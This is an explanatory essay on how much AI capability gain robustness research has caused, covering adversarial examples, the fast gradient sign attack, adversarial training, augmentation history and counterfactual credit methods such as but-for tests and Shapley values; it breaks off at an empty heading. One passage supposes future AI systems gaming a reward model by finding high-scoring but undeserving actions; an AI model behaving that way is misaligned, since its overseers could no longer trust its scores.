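# How much AI capability gain is due to robustness research: counterfactual credit and the role of motivation

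## Robustness research and the capability gains credited to it

Robustness research studies how to keep machine learning systems working when their inputs are unusual, corrupted or deliberately hostile, and many people in the field count it as a branch of AI safety. Some training techniques with roots in this research also make models more accurate on ordinary inputs. This troubles people who think AI is already advancing too fast, because it would mean that safety researchers have been speeding up the progress they worry about. Researchers disagree about how far this has happened, partly because they disagree about what the techniques do and what the field would have found without robustness research.

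### Accuracy, augmentation and attacks

Engineers might build a program that decides whether a photograph from a car's camera contains a stop sign. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. They feed it labelled photographs, compute a score for how wrong its answers are (the loss), and adjust the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Then they test it on photographs not used in training. If these come from the same sort of roads and cameras as the training photographs, the network's performance on them measures its generalization. The share it gets right is its clean accuracy, where "clean" means that nobody has tampered with the photographs.

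A network can do well on its training photographs but badly on new ones because it has learned to rely on incidental details of the training photographs. A standard remedy is data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the data. The builders crop, tilt or darken the stop-sign photographs, or add speckle, and keep the label the same, so that the network learns to ignore differences that don't matter.

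Robustness is a separate property from clean accuracy. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that a stop sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and that a car should sometimes disregard one, for instance when it appears on a shirt or when a traffic officer is holding it upside down. An ordinary test set contains few such cases, so a network can have excellent clean accuracy and still fail on them. As of 2021, enormous quantities of driving data had not solved the problem.

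So far the trouble is bad luck. It can also be malice. A perturbation is a small change to the input (or to the network's internal values or weights), and somebody who wants the car to miss the sign can choose the perturbation that does the most harm. The result is an adversarial example: a photograph that looks unchanged to a person and that the network gets wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of why this works. Much of what a network does is close to adding up pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. Shift every pixel by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that hurts, and the shifts add up. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the total moves by ε × m × n, which can be large for a photograph even though no single pixel has visibly changed. Their recipe for finding the perturbation η is one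 line:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the photograph, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and the recipe changes every pixel by ε in that direction. With a fairly large ε, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images from a standard set of handwritten digits.

Adversarial training turns the attack into teaching material. At each step the builders compute a perturbation that does great harm to the network as it currently stands, apply it to the stop-sign photograph, and train on the result with the label "stop sign". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a problem with two nested parts:

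min over θ of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the perturbation δ, within a size limit ε, that most increases the loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In practice the inner search is approximate.

Adversarial training is an unusual kind of data augmentation. Developers usually alter training inputs in ways they expect to meet in real use, such as a tilted camera. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that adversarial training instead uses inputs that would hardly ever occur naturally and that expose flaws in what the network has learned. Random noise is no substitute, because random shifts mostly cancel out. Networks that the team trained on noise of the same size still misread 86% to 90% of the adversarial digits, while adversarial training with a larger network reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

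Training on adversarial examples also reduced error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.782% with the larger network. That was the best reported result on this version of the task, although it was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% that other researchers had reached with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and has nothing to do with attackers. The later argument over credit therefore already applied in 2014, because adversarial examples had produced a real gain but an ordinary technique had reached about the same error rate.

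### Why robustness counts as safety, and why that worries some people

Hendrycks and colleagues divided safety research into four areas: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment (steering what models do), and systemic safety (addressing hazards in how people deploy models). *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) tied these areas to a formula from risk analysis, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, in which robustness lowers vulnerability. For example, using a more robust network in a car doesn't change the hazard posed by a doctored stop sign, but it makes the network less likely to misread the sign.

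They were also thinking about future AI systems, which might learn by trying to get high scores from a second model that stands in for human values. Such a system might find actions that score well without deserving to, much as an attacker finds ways to fool the stop-sign network. A more robust second model would make such actions harder to find.

Hendrycks and Mazeika used "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision making in typical environments. Vision researchers often use clean accuracy on a large set of photographs as a narrow stand-in for these, and in most of the evidence below "more capable" means "labels more pictures correctly". Commercial value is different, since a reliable stop-sign detector is easier to sell than an unreliable one with the same clean accuracy.

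A researcher can raise a safety score by building a model that is safer but otherwise no more capable, or by building one that is better at everything, so that its safety score rises with the rest. Hendrycks and Mazeika called the added general capability a capabilities externality, also known as "capabilities spillover". They considered its net effect on safety mixed, because a more intelligent system may avoid mistakes but may also do deliberate harm more effectively. A safety agenda that mostly produces intelligence can therefore make the risks arrive sooner. The textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* contains the same warning and recommends that researchers speed up safety relative to everything else.

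Training language models on human preferences, the method behind RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), is a plainer example than robustness research of safety work that also improves capabilities. Users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns to please them becomes smarter. Work on capabilities can also improve robustness. Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset, makes models more accurate and improves several measures of robustness. Many of the same methods serve both goals, so a clean division between them is unlikely.

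### How much there is to attribute

In the fifth post of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a review of safety research by area, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) concluded that vision researchers could quite easily work on robustness without advancing general capabilities. They held that nearly all methods for adversarial robustness in vision fail to improve clean accuracy, and that adversarial training lowers it dramatically. General progress in vision, in turn, barely helped adversarial robustness. In text, automated attacks did little for general capabilities, but adversarial examples written by people did seem to help. In listing criticisms of the area, they acknowledged that the methods avoided spillover largely because they made models worse at their main task.

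Later measurements in vision support the general picture. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with that of ordinary models of the same or similar design. The leaderboard uses the standard image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which hold small pictures in ten and a hundred categories, and ImageNet, which holds larger photographs in a thousand. Across four combinations of collection and attack, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate. The robust model was more accurate in only two comparisons, both by 0.4 points or less. About half of the comparisons used a related design because no figure had been published for the exact one, but the average gap is still 4 to 14 points when these are left out.

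The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has been shrinking. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, against 87.5% for the best ordinary model of the time; by 2024 the figures were 77.4% and 91.0%. Still, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) describes the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy as hard to handle. One explanation it reviews is that networks learn features that are useful but fragile. For example, a faint texture may appear with stop signs in nearly every photograph and so help clean accuracy, but an attacker can erase it with an invisible change. Adversarial training teaches the network not to rely on the texture, which lowers its clean accuracy.

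There have always been exceptions in which robustness methods improve accuracy on clean data. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists several. The most prominent is AdvProp, introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), which uses adversarial examples to raise the clean accuracy of large models. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), suitably chosen perturbations improved the recognition of unaltered recordings for both networks tested. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) reports a gain of about one point with a deliberately reduced training set. Scarce data may partly explain such gains, but it can't explain AdvProp's.

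*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training from the start to a model that matches images with captions, using web-scale data, and reported "little-to-no cost in clean data performance". The model labels 74.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 76.6% for a well-known OpenAI model trained without adversarial training, and still labels 60.0% correctly under an attack that reduces the OpenAI model to zero. It is also better at matching pictures to captions. But it is a bigger network trained on different and more plentiful data, so the comparison can't isolate what adversarial training contributed. Even without that problem, the ImageNet result is a small loss, which is good for safety but isn't evidence that robustness research improved capabilities.

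Bunzel's averages are also limited by their sample, which comes from a robustness leaderboard where people submit models they built to withstand attack. Someone who used adversarial examples to raise clean accuracy, and didn't mind losing the robustness, would have little reason to enter, even though this is exactly how robustness research could contribute to capabilities.

Robustness research also includes work beyond the adversarial kind that Woodside and Hendrycks judged. Researchers designed the augmentation methods AugMix and PixMix to handle corrupted and unusual images. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares them with plain training. They add 5 to 10 points of clean accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, AugMix makes almost no difference and PixMix lowers accuracy by 2.6 points. The CIFAR gains look large partly because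 the plain models were weak. They scored 90.3% on CIFAR-10, while Bunzel lists 93.0% for a small standard network. RandAugment, an augmentation method from mainstream research on accuracy, adds about as much as PixMix on both CIFAR datasets.

The 2022 view of text has held up less evenly, though its claim about human-written examples had good support. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had people write examples meant to fool a language model, retrained the model, and repeated this for 20 rounds. The task was to judge how one sentence relates to another. The resulting models made 26% fewer errors on an expert-curated test set than models trained on non-adversarial examples. Earlier efforts had stopped after one to three rounds and had not reliably produced gains beyond adversarial test data. The result covers only one task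 and a small set of source paragraphs, but it shows that data written to fool a model can improve its ordinary competence.

The evidence on automated attacks has shifted. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* credits FreeLB, a method that adds computed perturbations to a language model's input, with better generalization in most scenarios. This seems to conflict with the 2022 verdict, unless the gains were too small to count as marked. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Its attacker model altered images to defeat models that handle both pictures and text, and training on the altered images generally beat training on clean ones. One model gained 7.56 points over its starting level on a test of visual search. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), by contrast, adversarial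 training aimed to stop language models from giving harmful answers, and the best versions only stayed close to the original models in general usefulness.

The purpose of an attack may therefore matter more than whether a human or a machine wrote it. Models seem to get better at a task when trained on hard versions of it, and more restrained when trained on attempts to provoke bad behaviour. This is a guess from a handful of results, but it fits them better than the distinction between human and machine authors does.

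How much capability the field owes to robustness research depends on the few techniques that raised accuracy and that people went on to use. The evidence above doesn't settle the question, because "nearly all methods" refers only to the number of methods. If 99 out of 100 techniques lower accuracy but the other one becomes a standard part of training, the statement is true and the spillover is still large.

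To credit a capability gain to robustness research, we need to know whether researchers who only wanted better accuracy on ordinary photographs would have found the technique anyway, and how much later. It isn't enough to show that the technique works and that someone interested in robustness published it. We also need to decide whether motivation or effect determines what counts as a spillover from safety work. For example, a researcher might set out to protect a network that recognizes stop signs from attack, and find a trick that mainly makes it better at recognizing ordinary stop signs.

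## How to measure what would have happened without the research

Suppose the researcher who set out to protect the stop-sign network publishes the trick, and it raises clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. A natural way to decide whether the research deserves credit is to apply the but-for test. If the gain would have occurred without the research, the research made no difference to it.

Courts apply this test to decide whether a defendant caused a harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the test is appealing because it seems to isolate whether an act changed how things would otherwise have gone. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea. The encyclopedia's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes him as writing that the difference a cause makes "must be a difference from what would have happened without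 it".

When we apply the test to a discovery, we have to specify a date. *Modeling causal structure of science* applies it to the thermopile, an instrument for detecting radiant heat that Nobili and Melloni built in 1830. Without it, James Forbes would not have discovered in 1836 that radiant heat can be polarized, but he or someone else might have discovered it later. For the stop-sign trick, too, we need to know whether anybody else would have found it, and when.

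Nobody can observe what would have happened without the research. The encyclopedia's legal entry describes a case in which a defendant destroyed the life preserver on a tugboat and a crewman then fell overboard and drowned. To know whether the life preserver would have saved him, the court had to guess whether anyone would have thought to throw it, and thrown it in time and far enough. Likewise, to know whether the accuracy gain would have happened anyway, we have to guess whether somebody else would have thought of the stop-sign trick, tested it on a network where it works, and noticed that clean accuracy had gone up.

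### What to remove

Even with perfect evidence, the test has no definite answer until we specify what we are removing and what replaces it. In the tugboat case, we could imagine that the defendant left the life preserver alone, or that heavy seas destroyed it instead. For the stop-sign trick, we could remove the paper, the people who wrote it, or their interest in robustness.

Assuming that the team did the research but never published the paper changes the outcome least, because the team would still know the trick, would probably have told colleagues, and might already be using it in its own code. Other people would probably pick it up within months.

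If we remove the researchers, somebody else has to find the trick, perhaps a year later, and we also lose everything else the researchers did. If we put nothing in their place, we are assuming that they would otherwise have done nothing useful. Economists face the same choice when they value inventions. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010), a review of one method for doing this, explains that "growth accounting" implicitly assumes that the resources a new technology uses would otherwise have stayed idle. Growth accounting therefore always gives a higher estimate than a method that allows for other uses of those resources.

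Without the robustness motive, the same people, with the same skills and computers, would have been trying to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs. They might have found the trick just as soon, or sooner. But people chasing accuracy have little reason to attack their own network, so they might have missed it and found something else worth 0.5 points instead of the trick's 0.8. In that case, leaving other methods aside, the motive added 0.3 points for as long as the trick would have stayed undiscovered. If their other find had been worth 1.0 points, the motive would have held accuracy back by 0.2 points, even though the paper itself raised it.

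Removing the motive has a close parallel in law. In one case, a speeding train reached a spot on the line just as a tree fell there, and the tree hit it. The accident wouldn't have happened if the driver had never set out, but the driver's fault was speeding, so under one version of the test we should ask only whether the speeding was necessary for the accident. Arguably it wasn't, since the train would also have missed the tree if it had gone even faster. Similarly, we can assume the research still happened and ask whether its concern with robustness was necessary for the gain.

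Whether to remove the paper, the team or the motive depends on the decision being made. A team deciding whether to publish should imagine the world without the paper. A funder deciding whether to support the team should imagine its members in the jobs they would otherwise take. The dispute over robustness as a branch of safety is mainly about the motive, because it concerns what safety-minded researchers should work on.

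It also matters when the removal starts. On Lewis's standard reading, we hold the past fixed until just before the event we remove. If we remove AdvProp (2019), we keep the five years of published work on adversarial training before it, and mainstream researchers might have found something similar quite soon by reading robustness papers. To judge robustness research as a whole, we have to start the removal much earlier, so those researchers would have no such papers to read. Testing one paper at a time can therefore show that no single paper mattered much, even if the field as a whole mattered a lot.

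### The size of the contribution

We also have to decide what counts as the same trick. Nobody else would have produced the same algorithm under the same name, but somebody might well have produced another method that adds about 0.8 points. Some courts have dealt with a similar problem by describing the harm very precisely, as the burning of a house at the time and place and in the way it burned. The legal entry objects that, with enough detail, everything becomes a cause of everything else. It is better to compare the accuracy people would have had with and without the research, regardless of which methods produced that accuracy.

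The counterfactual contribution of a technique is then its gain minus the gain of the best substitute, added up from the date it arrived to the date it would otherwise have arrived:

C = Σ (gₜ − sₜ), for each year t from T₁ up to but not including T₂

Here gₜ is the accuracy the technique adds in year t, and sₜ is what the best available substitute would have added. T₁ is the year the technique arrived, and T₂ is the year it would have arrived without the research.

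For example, suppose the stop-sign trick adds 0.8 points, an existing augmentation method adds 0.6, and mainstream research would have found the trick a year later. If people use only one of the two methods, the contribution is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points for one year, or 0.2 "point-years".

This assumes that the trick replaces the older method. If the two gains add up, people who use both get 1.4 points, and people without the trick get 0.6. The contribution is then 0.8 points for one year, four times as much. Researchers can tell which case applies by training four networks: one with neither method, one with each alone, and one with both. The result may well fall in between. If both together add 1.0 points, the contribution is 0.4 points for one year.

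The choice of substitute can determine the result. In the 2014 experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training beat the team's own starting network but only matched dropout, so its contribution is close to zero if dropout is the substitute.

Economic historians have used this kind of comparison since the 1960s, when Robert Fogel valued American railroads in 1890 by estimating what it would have cost to move the same goods between the same places without them. Leunig recounts that, for farm produce travelling between regions, railroads saved more than a third of national income compared with horse-drawn wagons, but about 1% compared with canals. Fogel also pointed out that wide use doesn't prove high value, since railroads only slightly cheaper than canals could have taken nearly all the traffic. Similarly, every laboratory might adopt the stop-sign trick even if it were only 0.2 points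 better than the older method.

Without the invention, the substitute might also have been better. Fogel allowed for this by adding 5,000 miles of hypothetical canals that would have covered their costs if there were no railroads. Swisher, in *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*, modelled how profit-seeking builders would have extended the canal network. Without the stop-sign trick, researchers would likewise have had more reason to improve the older augmentation method, and its 0.6 points might have become 0.7 within the year. Such estimates are rough even for railroads, which are well documented. Fogel put the total saving at no more than 5% of national income, while the historian Albert Fishlow put it at about twice that.

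We can usually only guess at T₂. If mainstream researchers were equally likely to have needed one year or three, the average delay is two years. With a 0.2-point gain throughout the delay, the expected contribution is 0.4 point-years.

The formula also leaves out knock-on effects. One reply to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a forum post that asks for discoveries nobody else was close to making, disagrees with the post's suggestion that a discovery has little counterfactual impact if somebody else would soon have made it. Suppose a field makes one important discovery a year, and each depends on the one before. Making this year's discovery a year early brings all the later ones forward too, so the field stays a year ahead for as long as the pattern lasts. If each step were worth 0.8 points, the contribution would be 0.8 points every year, long after others would have made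 the first discovery.

That only works if later work was held up until the discovery was made. If researchers could have taken the next step without the stop-sign trick, finding it earlier speeds up nothing else. Anyone claiming a large knock-on effect therefore needs to name the later work that depended on the technique. Whether a gain still matters if it would have come later anyway is a separate question.

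### When two groups would each have been enough

If a robustness group and a mainstream group independently publish the same trick in the same month, the field would still have gotten it that month with only one of them. The but-for test therefore gives each group zero credit, although the field would have had to wait for the trick if neither had existed.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard legal example, two fires join and burn down a house, though either alone would have destroyed it. Courts find it absurd to conclude that neither fire caused the damage, and hold both culpable fire-starters liable. Lewis thought people had no clear judgement about such cases, so he didn't consider them a fair test of a theory. One alternative, the NESS test, counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the result. Each fire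 meets this condition, and so does each research group. But the test only separates causes from non-causes, so it can't be used to divide credit for the 0.8 points among the groups.

More often, one group makes a discovery first and another would have made it later. Carl Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* proposes valuing a discovery by how much longer people would have waited for it without the discoverer, so Scheele gets credit for making oxygen known about two years sooner. Courts follow a similar rule when one fire burns a house down just before another arrives. To count as a cause, a fire must have made the house burn down sooner. The contribution formula already works this way. One reader of the oxygen post added that the second group's work isn't wasted, because people who have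 made a discovery themselves understand it at once and can build on it. If so, the second group's but-for contribution is also above zero.

The Shapley value, from the branch of game theory that studies cooperation, divides the whole gain among the people involved. We imagine the groups joining one at a time, note how much each adds when it joins, and average over every possible order. For a group i among n groups:

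φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [ v(P and i together) − v(P) ]

Here P is the set of groups that joined before i, and v is the total gain a set of groups would have produced on its own. If either of two groups would have been enough alone, the first to join adds the whole gain and the second adds nothing. Each group joins first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the credit. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) likewise gives Newton and Leibniz half the credit each for calculus, whereas the but-for test gives them none.

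The two measures can also differ when one group is clearly ahead. In the earlier example, the stop-sign trick is worth 0.2 points a year more than the older method, and mainstream research would have found it a year later. Over ten years, the robustness group alone would have produced 2.0 point-years, the mainstream group alone 1.8, and both together 2.0.

| Order of joining | Robustness group adds | Mainstream group adds |
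|---|---|---|
| Robustness group first | 2.0 | 0 |
| Mainstream group first | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The robustness group's but-for contribution is 0.2 point-years, and its Shapley value is 1.1. Over twenty years, the but-for contribution stays at 0.2 while the Shapley value rises to 2.1, because the Shapley value also includes a world in which neither group exists and nobody ever finds the trick.

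The but-for test can also assign too much credit. Suppose the trick needed both an idea from the robustness group and training software from the mainstream group. If either had been missing, the field would have lost all 0.8 points, so the test credits each group with 0.8, for a total of 1.6. Shapley values always add up to the actual gain, and here they give each group 0.4.

### Which measure to use

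The but-for test suits decisions. A funder who wants to know whether a robustness grant will speed up AI should compare what is likely to happen with the grant and without it. The Shapley value is better for dividing up credit or blame afterwards, when several parties contributed and their shares should add up to the whole. The but-for test fits the worry about capabilities spillover, which is that AI progress came sooner than it would have without the research. A Shapley share of one half for robustness research wouldn't show that the research had sped up progress.

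Sempere thinks the Shapley value should guide decisions too. In one of his examples, twenty people can each join a project that needs all of them and is worth 100 in total, or work alone on projects worth 10 each. By the but-for measure, each person in the joint project is responsible for the full 100, so everyone joins, even though they would have produced 200 if they had all worked alone. In another example, ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first release does all the damage. Each can correctly say that the other nine would have done it anyway. The Shapley value gives each a tenth of the blame.

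Philosophers have argued over the same pattern. Derek Parfit once held that when several acts together do harm, it is a mistake to judge each act only by its own effects. Petersson (2004) says in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that this view rested mainly on intuitions about overdetermined harms. Parfit withdrew the view in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), and concluded that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. If one of the ten people with a copy of GPT-2 holds it back, that does no good if the others release theirs. Someone who can influence all ten, such as a funder or a conference, can apply the but-for test to all ten releases at once.

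The comments on *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* show how the Shapley value can mislead when other people's choices are already fixed. The post argued that charitable funders who consider only their but-for impact undervalue shared efforts, such as the three Western COVID vaccines that regulators authorized in late 2020. One commenter imagined three teams, each with a 50% chance of making a vaccine worth 8, at a cost of 2 per team. The expected net value is 2 with one team, 2 with two teams, and 1 with all three. If two teams are already at work, adding the third lowers the expected net value by 1. The third team's Shapley value is still one third, so it would join if it followed a rule of joining whenever that value was positive. Another commenter replied that teams should compare their Shapley value with what they could achieve elsewhere, which would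 often keep the extra team away.

The post's author argued that large funders meet the same partners repeatedly, so those partners' choices are rarely fixed. The author eventually agreed that Shapley values were the wrong tool, but insisted that telling people to "just model counterfactuals better" didn't solve the problem of cooperation either. This seems right, because if two laboratories will each respond to what the other does, an estimate of what would have happened without the research has to include those responses, which are hard to predict.

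The thread also shows how hindsight can distort the but-for test. Once three vaccines exist, each looks nearly worthless because the other two would have been enough. But when the work began, nobody knew which teams would succeed, and each had a 12.5% chance of being the only one that did. A robustness group starting a project also can't know whether mainstream researchers will find the same technique. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) similarly defines blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect given what the agent knows.

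Another objection is that Shapley values depend on how we group the people involved, even when the history is the same. Sempere describes a charity that reminds parents in an Indian state to have their children vaccinated. If we count the government as a single body, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If we count ten government bodies that all had to do their part, the charity's share falls to about 45,000. The same would happen with the stop-sign trick. If robustness research and mainstream research could each have produced it at about the same time, each gets half the credit. If we count mainstream research as nine separate laboratories, any of which could have produced it, robustness research gets a tenth.

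The nine laboratories would also get a tenth each, including those whose work added nothing to that of the others. One commenter on the vaccine post warned that people who try to maximize their own Shapley value might therefore do redundant work for the credit.

Finally, Shapley values require a lot of guesswork. To calculate them for ten groups, we would need to know what each of the 1,024 possible combinations of groups would have achieved. To apply the but-for test to robustness research as a whole, we only need to compare what happened with how the field would have developed without that research.

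## Techniques that generalization research already had

We can usually only guess when mainstream researchers would have found a technique by themselves, but sometimes we know they found it first. If people who only wanted better accuracy published a technique before anybody studied attacks on deep networks, robustness research can at most have revived it.

Research on adversarial examples in deep networks dates from 2013. By then, engineers had been altering training inputs for more than twenty years, mostly to make machines better at reading handwriting.

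### Noise and distorted handwriting

The simplest alteration is random noise. Each time the network sees a training image, engineers add a fresh random number to every pixel. Sietsma and Dow tested noise in a 1991 paper whose title, *Creating artificial neural networks that generalize*, states its aim. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, cites their work as experimental evidence that noise can improve generalization. Koistinen and Holmström (1991), in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training With Noise*, treated noisy copies of the training data as an existing proposal for improving generalization. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, list nine studies as examples of the benefit. Their explanation is that noise blurs the data. The network never sees exactly the same image twice, so it has trouble memorizing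 the training images.

Noise treats all changes to an image alike, but engineers often know which changes shouldn't affect its label. A handwritten 3 is still a 3 after a small shift or tilt, and by 1990 people were training on shifted and tilted copies. In *Tangent Prop* (1992), Simard, Victorri and colleagues objected that engineers had to choose how far to distort the images and how many copies to make, and that training was slow because the copies were so similar to the originals.

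Their alternative does not need distorted copies of the images. The engineers rotate a digit by a tiny angle, subtract the original image and divide by the angle. This tangent vector gives the direction in which the pixel values change as the digit rotates. Training then penalizes any change in the network's output along that direction. On a small test problem, the method converged after 1,300 passes through the data, compared with 8,000 for training on distorted copies. Each pass also took less time, so the method was about ten times faster overall. The stated aims were to cut training time, use less data, and let engineers specify how a network should generalize. Todd Leen later connected the two approaches by showing that training on transformed copies amounts to adding a penalty to the loss.

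Yann Le Cun, who worked on tangent propagation, also helped develop double backpropagation. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) sought to improve a character recognizer's performance on test data by "minimizing the change in the output due to small changes in the input". A reader today who saw that phrase without the title would probably think it described a defence against adversarial examples.

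A decade later, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt used distorted copies again in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), which aimed to give engineers a simple recipe for reading documents. They moved each pixel by a random amount, smoothed the movements so that neighbouring pixels moved together, and scaled the result. The digits looked as if the writer's hand had twitched. They tested this on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits that Goodfellow and colleagues later used. A two-layer network misread 1.6% of test digits when trained without distortions, 1.1% with simple distortions such as shifts and rotations, and 0.7% with the smoothed random ones. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, reached 0.4%, the best result known at the time.

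The 0.7% error rate is already lower than the 0.782% that adversarial training reached on the same digits in 2014. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 2014 version of the task excluded methods that use the layout of the pixels, and the wobble is one of them. It still shows how much accuracy engineers could gain by training on altered images without thinking about attackers.

*Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2008) introduced the last of these early methods, with robustness as a means to better classification. Deep networks were hard to train from random weights, so the team looked for better starting weights. An autoencoder is a network that turns an image into an internal representation and then rebuilds the image from it. The team set a random share of the pixels to zero and trained the autoencoder to rebuild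 the undamaged image. They stacked several layers trained this way, then trained the whole stack to classify ordinary images. They reasoned that a good representation captures structure spread over many pixels, so it should be possible to recover it from only some of them, much as people recognize half-hidden objects.

Whether this was a new idea depends on how closely two methods have to match to count as the same. Vincent and colleagues distinguished their method from adding small random noise because theirs destroys a lot of information and forces the network to fill in the gaps. They also acknowledged that researchers had used autoencoders to remove noise as early as 1987, for a different purpose. *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* (2015) applies a looser standard and describes denoising autoencoders as using the same principle as Sietsma and Dow.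 A looser standard gives any technique more predecessors and leaves less credit for later researchers.

### From random noise to the worst case

Random noise and adversarial attacks look like different things, but for small changes the mathematics is closely related. Bishop supplied the first half of the link. Suppose that a network gives the output y for an image x, that the correct answer is t, and that the loss is the squared error (y − t)². We add random noise ξ with standard deviation σ to each pixel. If the noise is small, the new output is approximately

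y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢgᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼhᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to pixel i, and the hᵢⱼ describe how the output curves. Now we compute the squared error and average it over the noise. Each ξᵢ is positive as often as negative, so the terms with a single ξᵢ average to zero. This leaves

average loss ≈ (y − t)² + σ² Σᵢ gᵢ² + σ² (y − t) Σᵢ hᵢᵢ

The middle term penalizes sensitivity, since it grows when small changes to the pixels change the output a lot. The last term takes a lot of computation and can become very negative, so an engineer can't safely use the formula in place of noise. Webb had derived an equivalent formula in 1993, and Matsuoka had attempted something similar in 1992 but made a mistake in the expansion.

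Bishop showed that the nuisance term is negligible when the noise is small and data is plentiful. A sufficiently flexible network, trained until its loss is as low as possible, gives the average correct answer for each input, apart from a small correction due to the noise. The errors y − t therefore average almost to zero, which makes the nuisance term almost zero too. The remaining penalty, σ² Σᵢ gᵢ², is a Tikhonov regularizer, a type of penalty mathematicians use to favour smooth solutions. An engineer can add it to the loss directly instead of training with noise.

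For the adversarial half, we replace the average over random changes with the single most harmful change. Let L be the loss and δ a change to the image of length at most ε. Over a short distance the loss is nearly a straight slope, so the most harmful δ points directly uphill, along the gradient:

max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε ‖∇ₓL‖

To first order, then, training on small worst-case changes is the same as penalizing the size of the loss gradient. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the best attack is the sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, and the gradient's size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

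A model that takes only two pixels as input shows the difference. It multiplies the pixels by weights of 3 and 4 and adds the results. Its output for one image is too high by 1, so the loss is 1² = 1.

Adding random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each pixel shifts the output by a random amount with variance 0.1² × (3² + 4²) = 0.25, so the expected loss rises from 1 to 1.25. The formula is exact here because the model is linear and so has no curvature.

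An attacker who may change the image by a total length of 0.1 would move the pixels by 0.06 and 0.08, in proportion to the weights. This shifts the output by 0.06 × 3 + 0.08 × 4 = 0.5. The error becomes 1.5 and the loss 2.25. We can split the result into parts:

(1 + 0.5)² = 1 + 1.0 + 0.25

The 0.25 is the same penalty that random noise produced. The adversarial version adds another 1.0, which is ε times the length of the loss gradient (10 here). Random noise adds no such term because it shifts the output in the helpful direction as often as in the harmful one. A shift of 0.5 gives a loss of 2.25 in the harmful direction and 0.25 in the other, for an average of 1.25.

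The extra term depends on how wrong the model already is:

| Error in the output | Ordinary loss | Expected loss with noise | Worst-case loss | Extra from the worst case | Squared length of loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 6.25 | 2.0 | 400 |

Noise adds the same penalty to every image, while the adversarial version adds more for images that the model gets wrong. Double backpropagation penalizes the quantity in the last column, which is also zero when the model is exactly right and grows with the error. In this respect, the method that Drucker and Le Cun designed for reading characters is closer to adversarial training than to random noise.

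For a linear model, the attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the square root of the number of pixels. On an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, a worst-case change to the image shifts the model's output 28 times as far as typical random noise of the same overall length.

The link also weakens as the changes get larger. In the two-pixel example, the first-order formula predicts a worst-case loss of 2.0, close to the true value of 2.25. If the attacker can make a change of length 0.5, the formula predicts 6.0, but the true value is 12.25. The loss of a deep network can curve much more irregularly than the loss in this example, so a gradient penalty is a good stand-in only for weak attacks.

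### How robustness researchers returned to these tools

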